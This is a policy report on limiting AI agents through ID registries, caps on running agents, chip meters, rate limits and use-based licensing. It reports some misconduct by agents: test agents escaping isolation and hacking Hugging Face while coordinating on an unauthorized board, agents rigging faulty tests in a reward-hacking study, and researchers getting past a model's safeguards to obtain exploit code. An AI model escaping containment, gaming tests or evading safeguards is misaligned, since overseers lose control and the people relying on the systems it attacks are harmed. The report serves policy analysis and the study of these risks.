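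The bill would probably increase the number of agents in use. Tech Policy Press described it as a consumer-protection measure that seeks more competition and choice among agents. Big platforms would have to give outside agents access on fair terms, including agents that compete with their own. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user. These agents don't need the special interface, so they may never encounter the registry.

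A second American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down potentially dangerous agents on government and corporate networks. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported in September that members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had introduced it.

Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said in August that AI agents needed a common identity system and that the government didn't yet have one across its agencies. His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Agents are much easier to count inside an agency than on the open internet, because the same administrators can issue the IDs, control the servers and block anything without an ID.

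### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone further toward a public register. On June 17, 2026, its government announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* called this the first concrete government proposal of its kind. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, a user could, for example, allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document, or make payments up to a set amount.

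The plan builds on the personal code that every Estonian resident has, which banks, pharmacies and state registers all use to identify them. The code isn't secret, and nobody can log in with it alone. As Ilves described the plan in August, a person would get a second code in the same format, probably starting with a 9, in a separate register. This second code would belong to the person, who could let one or many agents use it. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's point that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day and would need only one such identity for all of them.

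By October the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that in the first stage, companies could no longer register agents and each individual could register only one. The government would see how this worked before going further. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

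In 11 pages of comments, Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous in its current form. Arne Ansper, a manager there, said that registering an agent wouldn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that was as strong as the national ID card. He said that if people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, security would get worse overall. In the example of Anna's train ticket, the register would record that the agent was hers, but wouldn't by itself give the railway a signature to check.

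No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet approved it anyway on November 12, as a bill to amend the Public Information Act. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill still needed a vote in parliament.

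The narrower plan would limit the number of registered agents, but not necessarily the number running. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so with one code each they could register at most about 1.4 million agents. Unless the state can tell which instance is using a code, an Estonian with one registered agent could run fifty copies of it. The plan also lets people register agents, but nothing in its reported terms makes unregistered ones illegal.

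### Would IDs limit the number of agents?

IDs can limit how many agents are at work only if services turn away agents without one and each ID depends on something scarce. Otherwise, operators could run agents without IDs or get as many IDs as they wanted.

Some services have good reasons to require IDs. A bank that lets the wrong agent move money may have to refund it, and a tax office needs to know who filed a return. An online shop, however, loses a sale each time it refuses an agent acting for a paying customer. Checks are therefore likely to be strict at banks and government offices and much looser elsewhere.

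Even a strict service has to recognize an agent before it can ask for an ID. An agent that works through an ordinary browser can look much like a person, and will probably look more like one as models improve. The service could ask all visitors without an agent ID to prove that they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain et al., 2024) describes a way to do this without revealing the visitor's name. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which they use to show that they are real. But then everyone would need a credential to use the web, including people who have never used an agent, and someone could still pass the check and let an agent take over.

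Keeping agent IDs scarce would be just as hard. Websites already have credentials, the certificates behind the padlock symbol in a browser. Since 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt has issued these automatically and for free, which was very good for security but did not limit the number of websites. If agent IDs developed in the same way, they would make agents easier to trace but would not limit their number.

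A government could tie IDs to people instead. If each of 10 million citizens could have three, there would be at most 30 million IDs. But a company that wanted 9,000 agents could pay 3,000 people to use their IDs, much as criminals pay "money mules" for the use of their bank accounts. Companies would also want their own IDs, and could get extra ones through subsidiaries, as they could with customer quotas. A fee for each ID is simpler to run. At $10 a day, a spammer with 100,000 agents would pay $1 million a day, but a law firm whose agent does $500 worth of work a day would hardly notice.

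Several agents can also share one ID. A website might flag an ID that sent requests from 500 places at once, but an operator can route all the requests through one server. The operator can also spread the requests over many websites, so that only someone with all the records would notice the sharing, as with customers who split their use among providers.

Websites can more easily limit what each ID does. If a site accepts 60 requests a minute from one ID, it matters little to the site whether one agent sends all 60 or 60 agents send one each. This rate limit restricts the load on the site and the damage one user's agents can do there. It doesn't limit how much inference takes place before each request, and an agent may work for an hour before sending one.

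Many agents also never visit a service that would check their IDs. A company can have thousands of agents write software on its own servers, and an AI lab can use its agents for research. These agents might use the open web only to read pages that don't require a login. They may account for a large part of total inference, and ID checks would miss them just as customer quotas miss a lab's private use.

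Agents that break into a system don't need an ID either. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The agents got in through security flaws, so requiring agents to show an ID when they log in would not have stopped them. IDs inside OpenAI's network might have helped the company notice sooner that agents were where they shouldn't be.

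IDs can still be useful for limiting agents, because a limit on what agents do at banks or government offices requires some way to recognize them. IDs would also give a government a reasonable idea of how many people openly use agents for such tasks, but a poor idea of how many agents are running, because one ID may stand for a thousand instances and many instances will have no ID.

### Recognition across borders

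An agent working for someone in Tallinn may try to buy from a shop in Seoul, and the shop would have to check a credential from an issuer it has never dealt with. Solutions to this problem exist for passports and websites.

The chip in an electronic passport stores the holder's details, digitally signed by the issuing state. A computer at the border checks the signature with that state's public key. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the format and runs a directory through which states can share their keys, so the border officer doesn't have to contact the issuing country.

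On the web, private companies decide whom to trust. A browser accepts a website's certificate if it comes from an authority on the browser's list, and the browser's maker can remove authorities from it. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

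For agents, countries would need a common format, a way to share keys, and a fast way to tell each other about revoked credentials. These are mostly engineering problems. Countries would also have to agree on how carefully an issuer must check its customers and on what one ID stands for. If Estonia gives one ID to each person and South Korea gives one to each instance, adding their ID counts together produces a meaningless number. The law would need updating too. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Warner bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, even within the United States.

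Someone would also need the power to exclude dishonest issuers, which is much harder when the issuer is a state. In 2018 Britain charged two Russians with the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. The British government said they were military intelligence officers who had entered the country on genuine Russian passports under false names. A border computer can confirm that Russia issued a passport, but not that the name in it is real. Similarly, a state that had agreed to a limit on agent IDs could secretly issue more to itself, and each would pass every technical check.

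The web has a partial remedy for certificates issued in secret. Major browsers now require certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, and warn users about certificates that aren't in one. If services required the same for agent IDs, foreign governments could count how many each country had issued for use at those services. A country could also limit how many foreign agents it admits to its own services, as it does with visas, and enforce the limit without inspecting anything abroad. Neither measure would cover agents that work only inside another country's ministries, companies or labs, because they never need access to a foreign website.

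## Could a rule limit how many AI agents run at once?

A government could try to limit agents directly by capping how many may run in the country at once. This would make sense only if the number of agents matters as well as how capable each one is.

### Why numbers might matter

A thousand copies of a model can attack a thousand computer systems at once, even if each copy is no better at hacking than one skilled person. Agents may also behave differently in groups than alone, and two studies from November 2026 tested this.

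*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code just to satisfy them, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

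Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw the code cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

The largest groups were 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. It reached 44 percent among those with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent among those without one. Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When agents had no earlier work to look at, 2 of 159 cheated in teams of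 256, and none of 155 cheated in teams of seven.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

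With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models.

Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. These results come from Claude models, so other companies' models may differ.

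Neither study tested anything like a national total, and any plausible national cap would still allow thousands of networks of 256 agents. The problems in both studies came from whose work the agents could see and who was responsible for the result. A team of only nine agents can overlook a dying patient. Agents can't copy each other's cheats if they never see each other's work, even if ten million are running. A government worried about these effects would do better to regulate how companies organize teams of agents.

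### How many agents the world's chips could run

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The estimate covers all of these chips at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, with roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI used 111 real test runs of a closely related model to correct for inefficiencies.

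The answer was 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second. If one agent writes 50 tokens per second, which is an assumption, dividing by 50 gives the number of agents:

| Tokens the model reads to write 1,000 | World output per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

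The chips and the model are the same in all three rows. The range is so wide because reading takes computation too. The model has to process all of its input before it writes anything, then reread its stored record of that input for every new token. The longer the input, the fewer requests a server can handle at once.

Agents often have long inputs because their history grows as they work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at a given speed. Inputs in those sessions average about 27,000 tokens, so 120 million is probably the best of the three figures for coding agents.

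On the benchmark, Nvidia reported 57.5 agents per GB300 chip at 30 tokens per second with a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300s could run about 86 million agents. Epoch AI's middle row gives 200 million agents at the same speed, a little over 100 million of them on GB300s, so the two methods agree fairly well.

The older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip, about one-fortieth as many as the GB300, although the GB300 performs only about two and a half times as many operations per second at 16-bit precision. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system itself and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Still, to estimate how many agents a country could run, an inspector would need to know which chips it has as well as their total computing power.

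These figures have grown since. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, and its computing power 2.6 times. If capacity grew at that rate throughout 2026, the range would now be about 46 million to 1.8 billion agents. Each unit of computing power would support about 77 percent more agents than a year earlier. A chip cap measured in computing power would therefore let the number of agents rise as owners replaced old chips with new ones.

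All these numbers describe what the chips could support if they did nothing else. The chips are also used to train models and answer ordinary questions. The estimate also leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Nobody seems to know how many agents are actually running.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose a software company has three sessions open at noon. In one, the main agent has divided a job among 20 sub-agents and is waiting for them. Fifteen are writing code, and five are waiting for a test to finish. The other two sessions are idle because their users are at lunch.

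| What the regulator counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Open sessions | 3 |
| Sessions with work in progress | 1 |
| All agents, including sub-agents and idle ones | 23 |
| Agents writing at that moment | 15 |
| Running copies of the model | Perhaps 1 |

The last row is so low because one copy of a model can serve many agents. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 chips must handle about 870 requests of the shortest kind at once to reach full output, and all of those requests share one copy of the weights.

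Researchers don't agree on how to count agents either. Vaid reports 20,111 agents, but that total counts an agent again in every round, so 408 agents that worked for three rounds appear as 1,224. Counting each agent once in that experiment and in the networks of 256 would reduce the total to about 12,400. Artificial Analysis counts an agent as active while it waits for a tool, typically for about a second. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* treats sub-agents as parallel branches of a session.

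Companies would adapt to whichever definition the government chose. If the cap counted sessions, a company could put all its work into one session with a thousand sub-agents. If the cap included idle agents, a company could save each agent's history, shut the agent down, and restart it when there was work to do. Counting only agents that are generating text would avoid the second problem, but the number would change from second to second, and only the server operator could see it.

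### Counting agents or counting work

Even with a perfect definition, a cap on the number of agents would not limit how much they do. Suppose a country allows one million agents and, at first, each writes 50 tokens per second for eight hours a day. The companies that run them then make three changes, one after another:

| | Tokens per second, each | Hours per day | Total tokens per day | Computation, compared with the start |
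|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 8 | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| Faster agents | 180 | 8 | 5.2 trillion | 3.6 times |
| Longer tasks, so agents run day and night | 180 | 24 | 15.6 trillion | 10.8 times |
| A model that uses ten times as many parameters | 180 | 24 | 15.6 trillion | 108 times |

The country still has one million agents. The faster speed is realistic, since 180 tokens per second was the top speed target for DeepSeek V4 Pro when Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark.

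Artificial Analysis explains that a system serving fewer, faster agents produces fewer tokens in total, so companies would need more chips for the same output. A cap on agents would therefore make AI work more expensive, but a company with enough money and chips could keep expanding. Running agents at high speed is also getting cheaper. Nvidia measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on its next generation of racks when each user gets 160 tokens per second.

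A cap on agent-hours, meaning the number of agents multiplied by the time they run, would prevent only the increase in the third row. A cap on tokens would prevent the increases in the second and third rows, but not the fourth unless the regulator weighted tokens by model size. The regulator would also have to adjust for input length, because Epoch AI estimates that the same chips generate 40 times fewer tokens when the input is 128,000 tokens long than when it is 8,000. With all these adjustments, the regulator would in effect be capping computation, which would be simpler to measure directly.

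Artificial Analysis itself has moved away from counting agents. In June, its main result was the number of agents a system could serve per megawatt. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the primary result is now total tokens per second, including tokens the model reads. Computation is probably also easier to verify than the number of agents. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) gave examples of what outsiders could check now or in the near future. These include the amount of computing power and how much of it goes to training or inference, but not the number of agents.

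Counting agents still makes sense where the harm depends on how many separate actors there appear to be, for example if a million agents comment on a proposed law under a million names. But the government office receiving the comments can limit this itself, without a national cap.

### Rate limits as a cap

Model providers already use rate limits, which could enforce a cap on work. Each customer has an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Every request uses up part of it, and when it runs out, the server refuses further requests until it has refilled. Providers use these limits to share out their capacity and to stop runaway programs.

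How many agents a rate limit allows depends on what it measures. Suppose a customer may send 600 requests per minute, or ten per second. If each takes 20 seconds to answer, about 200 are in progress at any time. If each takes two minutes, about 1,200 are. The general rule is:

requests in progress = requests per second × seconds per request

A limit on requests therefore allows more simultaneous work as tasks get longer. A limit on tokens caps the total amount that agents write, however many the customer runs. An allowance of 300,000 output tokens per minute is 5,000 per second, which is enough for 100 agents at 50 tokens per second or 500 agents at 10. A provider could also limit the number of open requests. This comes closest to a cap on agents, but it would not count agents that are waiting for a tool, because they have no request open.

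Companies that use agents set limits too, mostly to control costs. The consulting firm EY (2026) describes spending ceilings, caps on the number of calls, and "kill switches". Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, slightly more than one agent would write in 24 hours at 50 tokens per second. It buys about 25 million from Kimi K2.6, enough for nearly six agents at that speed.

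To turn rate limits into a national cap, a government would give each provider a share of the national total. It would be better to apply that share to the tokens a provider delivers than to the sum of its customers' limits, because customers rarely use their full allowance. Suppose a provider has a million customers, each allowed 1,000 tokens per second, who use 5 percent of that on average. Their limits add up to a billion tokens per second, but the provider delivers 50 million. If the government capped the sum of the limits at 50 million, each customer's allowance would fall to 50 tokens per second, enough for one agent, even at night when the servers were half empty. If it capped delivered tokens instead, the provider would slow down or queue requests when the total got close to the cap, as it presumably does already when its servers are full.

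Like customer quotas, this kind of cap would miss a lab's own research agents unless it explicitly covered internal use. Epoch AI notes that the top labs don't use most of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster than the industry's as a whole in 2025. Limits on only a few top labs would therefore leave most of the world's AI computing power uncovered.

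### Meters inside the chips

Another option is to put the limit in the hardware. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that countries should prevent superintelligence partly by capping computation. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The proposal, set out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, includes licenses for inference, which would work roughly like this:

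1. Each chip contains a secret cryptographic key that its owner can't read or copy.
2. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, sends it a signed license for a certain amount of work, measured in time, operations or possibly tokens.
3. The chip runs the model and counts down.
4. When the license runs out, the chip stops until the governor sends another.

If each license covers only a short period, the governor can switch off a model by not renewing its license. Several governors could share control, so that a chip would need signatures from, say, three of five. Sharing control could matter a great deal between countries, because whoever controls the licenses could shut down another country's AI.

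The proposal would also limit inference to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. A model that exceeded the limit would be illegal until countries agreed to raise it. Because the limit applies to each AI system and not to a country, a company could run ten separate systems, each just below it.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as all the computation that could have affected an output, divided by the time since the previous output. If 500 sub-agents work on one answer, the rate includes all their computation, whether they count as one agent or 500.

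The limit would still allow very large teams of agents. A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10¹³ operations per second. Ten million such agents would fit within the limit. If each also read 25 new tokens for every token it wrote, the number would fall to about 385,000. Aguirre wants to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and the limit would probably do little to restrict ordinary use of agents.

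The same meters could enforce a national cap if the governor issued licenses only up to a fixed total. The cap would also apply to labs' internal use and downloaded models, which rate limits can miss. But it would cover only chips with working meters, so a government would still need a chip count to find the chips without them. Aguirre thinks software and firmware updates could add many of the functions to existing chips, but a robust version would need new hardware. Meters good enough for a treaty don't exist yet.

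### Has anyone proposed a national limit?

As of early December 2026, no government or treaty draft appears to have proposed a national limit on the number of agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty restricts training and monitors chips but does not limit the number of agents. Estonia's plan comes closer but limits only registrations.

The American bills have other aims. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported that the Stop Rogue AI Act, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, would set security standards for companies. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go much further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explained that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and labs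 would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI. The department could set the threshold for "advanced" and change it over time.

Specialists in how agents interact haven't called for a cap either. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* summarized a workshop held with the Brookings Institution. It recommended measures that could apply to any number of agents: agent IDs, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

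## Could governments license AI by what it is used for?

Under a use-based license, permission to run a model would depend on the purpose, the user or the volume of use, much as a pharmacist may sell aspirin to anyone but morphine only to people with a prescription. A limit on tokens or agents, like a chip cap, applies equally to cancer research and cyberattacks, but governments often care more about what AI is used for than about the total amount of use.

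People use "licensing AI" for at least four different rules, and most of them don't limit how much AI anyone uses:

| Rule | What someone has to decide | Example | Does it limit the amount of inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Whether a company may offer a model at all | China's filing system | No, an approved model can run on any number of chips |
| Permission by user or purpose | Who may use a model, and for what | Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos | No, only the kind |
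| Volume license | How much a license holder may use | American quotas for opioids; none for AI | Yes, for the uses that need a license |
| Compute allocation | What share of its computing power a company spends on each activity | A 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project | No, and it would probably increase public use |

### Approval before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials call this a filing system, but it works much like a license because companies generally wait for approval before they launch. The rules exempt research and companies' internal use, and they don't limit how many people can use an approved service.

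The United States has a voluntary version, which President Trump set up by executive order on June 2, 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can also work with officials to choose those partners.

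Under the order's wording, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license. The order doesn't forbid officials from requiring one under another law, and it couldn't stop Congress from creating one. Its wording is therefore narrower than Mills (2026) suggested in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, which described the order as explicitly ruling out mandatory licensing.

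Some members of Congress want to make the government's review compulsory. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Mills reported that the American AI Security Act, introduced in September 2026, would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

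The licensing requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, applies to the organizations that audit large developers, according to the bill's text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the developers would have to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports.

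None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) described the White House's opposition to regulating AI as "steadfast". Even if the bills passed, they would have little effect on the scale of deployment. A government can block public use of a model by refusing to approve it, but customers can still use the previous model as much as they like.

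### One model under two names

The most detailed working example of permission by user comes from a company, Anthropic, which released a single model as two products on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that an answer useful to a security professional or a biologist can be dangerous if a criminal gets it.

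Fable depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Flagged requests still used inference, so the safeguards changed which model people used but not how much they used AI.

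Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November versions of Fable and Mythos are again the same underlying model. Most users lose very little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and the gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

Security teams that want fewer restrictions can apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

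| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

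To pass the checks, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. At every level of access, the company bans certain activities, including extortion and election interference, and it can withdraw access at any time.

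Approval covers only an organization's own systems unless the organization gets separate permission to work for clients. A security firm can get permission to use Claude on clients' behalf and give them a finished report, but it can't yet get permission to sell a product that lets clients prompt the model directly. At least in principle, this deals with the reseller problem that weakens customer quotas, because the people Anthropic has checked stay in control of the model.

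The caps of 75 and 25 limit how many people can use the AI, but not how much work each person can have it do. If 25 approved users each ran 100 agents at 50 tokens per second, they would produce 10.8 billion tokens a day. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, this would cost about $432,000 a day, so most organizations would probably reach the limit of their budgets long before they ran out of approved users.

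### Eighteen days of export controls

In a letter dated June 12, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

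A US government directive restricting access to two Anthropic models by nationality took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The department then eased its restrictions in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described a June 26 letter that let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license. A third letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), ended the license requirement for both models on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its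 new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The department's legal power to do this is doubtful. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the technology has to be released, which normally means handing over something like source code. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never see the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore found it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release.

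The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay compares this with software, where a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program. Even so, the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The department also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. One company sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

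Anthropic objected to the way the government had acted, but it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. Its policy framework from the same month took a similar position, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported.

Even these controls did not limit total inference. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could move their work to those or to a competitor's.

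### Judging what a model is used for

The main objection to licensing AI by use is that permitting a general-purpose model for a good use also permits the bad ones. The same model can help with homework in one conversation and malware in the next, without any change to its weights. Licensing works for chemical plants partly because a plant can't quickly be converted to an unrelated use.

Supporters can reply that nobody has to judge a prompt on its own. A provider also knows something about who the customer is, which tools the model can use, and what the customer has asked for over weeks or months.

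The report that led to the June controls shows why the prompt alone isn't enough to tell what a model is being used for. Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards essentially by asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. Programmers make that request every day, but a list of flaws is also useful to someone who wants to break in. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

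According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also found that every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A strict license for one model would therefore not have kept that code from anyone.

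Knowing the customer helps a lot, because an established testing firm that asks for the flaws in a program is probably doing its job. The provider still can't easily tell whether the program's owner has agreed to the test, so Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. An honest firm can also have a dishonest employee or lose a password. The two higher levels of access therefore require background checks and logins that resist phishing.

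An agent whose tools only let it read its owner's code can do less damage than one whose tools let it connect to any computer on the internet, and Anthropic requires controls on outgoing network traffic for the higher levels. But tools are harder to judge, because the customer usually builds them. A customer could give an agent a tool called "test server" that actually connects to a hospital, and the provider might see only the name and some text going back and forth.

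A pattern of requests can reveal an attack even when each request looks innocent. For this reason, Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, even for business customers. But a pattern takes time to appear, and an attacker may have finished by then. An attacker can also split the job among several providers, just as they could to get around customer quotas.

All these signals work best for known customers who do the same kind of work repeatedly, and worst for strangers. Suppose a million people use Fable once each, 100 of them are planning an attack, and the classifiers flag 5 percent of sessions. Even if the classifiers catch every attacker, 49,900 of the 50,000 flagged sessions are harmless. Anthropic can accept this because those users still get an answer from a weaker model within seconds. A law that made each of them apply for a license and wait two weeks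 would be a much greater burden.

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by regulating the organization that uses AI for a particular purpose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for others, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and most other uses have few or no specific duties. The duties phase in over several years. The system is looser than licensing because companies can check their own compliance for most of the strictly regulated uses. The act's training thresholds are separate from these rules.

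A bank supervisor can find out that a bank uses AI to approve loans without reading its prompts, because the bank makes its decisions openly and is accountable for them. Licensing by use works much less well against people who hide what they are doing. It also doesn't limit how much AI is used, so a bank that meets the requirements may assess any number of applicants.

Use-based licensing is more practical for regulated professions and a few dangerous specialties than for AI use in general. It depends on a provider that can refuse requests, so it doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves.

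### Licenses with a volume limit

American law restricts both what some drugs may be used for and how much of them may be made. Doctors decide which patients need oxycodone, for example, and each year the Drug Enforcement Administration sets the total amount that manufacturers may produce and divides it among them.

A volume license for AI could work similarly. A regulator might allow a security company to use 5 billion tokens a month of a model like Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. The provider would enforce the allowance as it already enforces its rate limits, and the regulator could cap the total tokens used for this purpose by limiting the allowances it granted.

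When Fable launched, more than 95 percent of sessions never touched the sensitive subjects. If only those subjects required a license, nearly all use of the model would remain unlimited. To limit total use, the government would also have to give every student and accountant an allowance, and the purpose of their work would then hardly matter. A cap on each provider's total sales would achieve the same limit with far less paperwork.

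The regulator would also have to decide how much AI each licensed user needs. Doctors' prescriptions give officials some idea of how much oxycodone patients need, but the agency still raised the quota severalfold between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were climbing. Nobody has comparable figures for how many tokens a hospital needs, and the answer would change with every new model. Hospitals and companies would have good reason to ask for too much, and they might use what was left of a medical research allowance for marketing.

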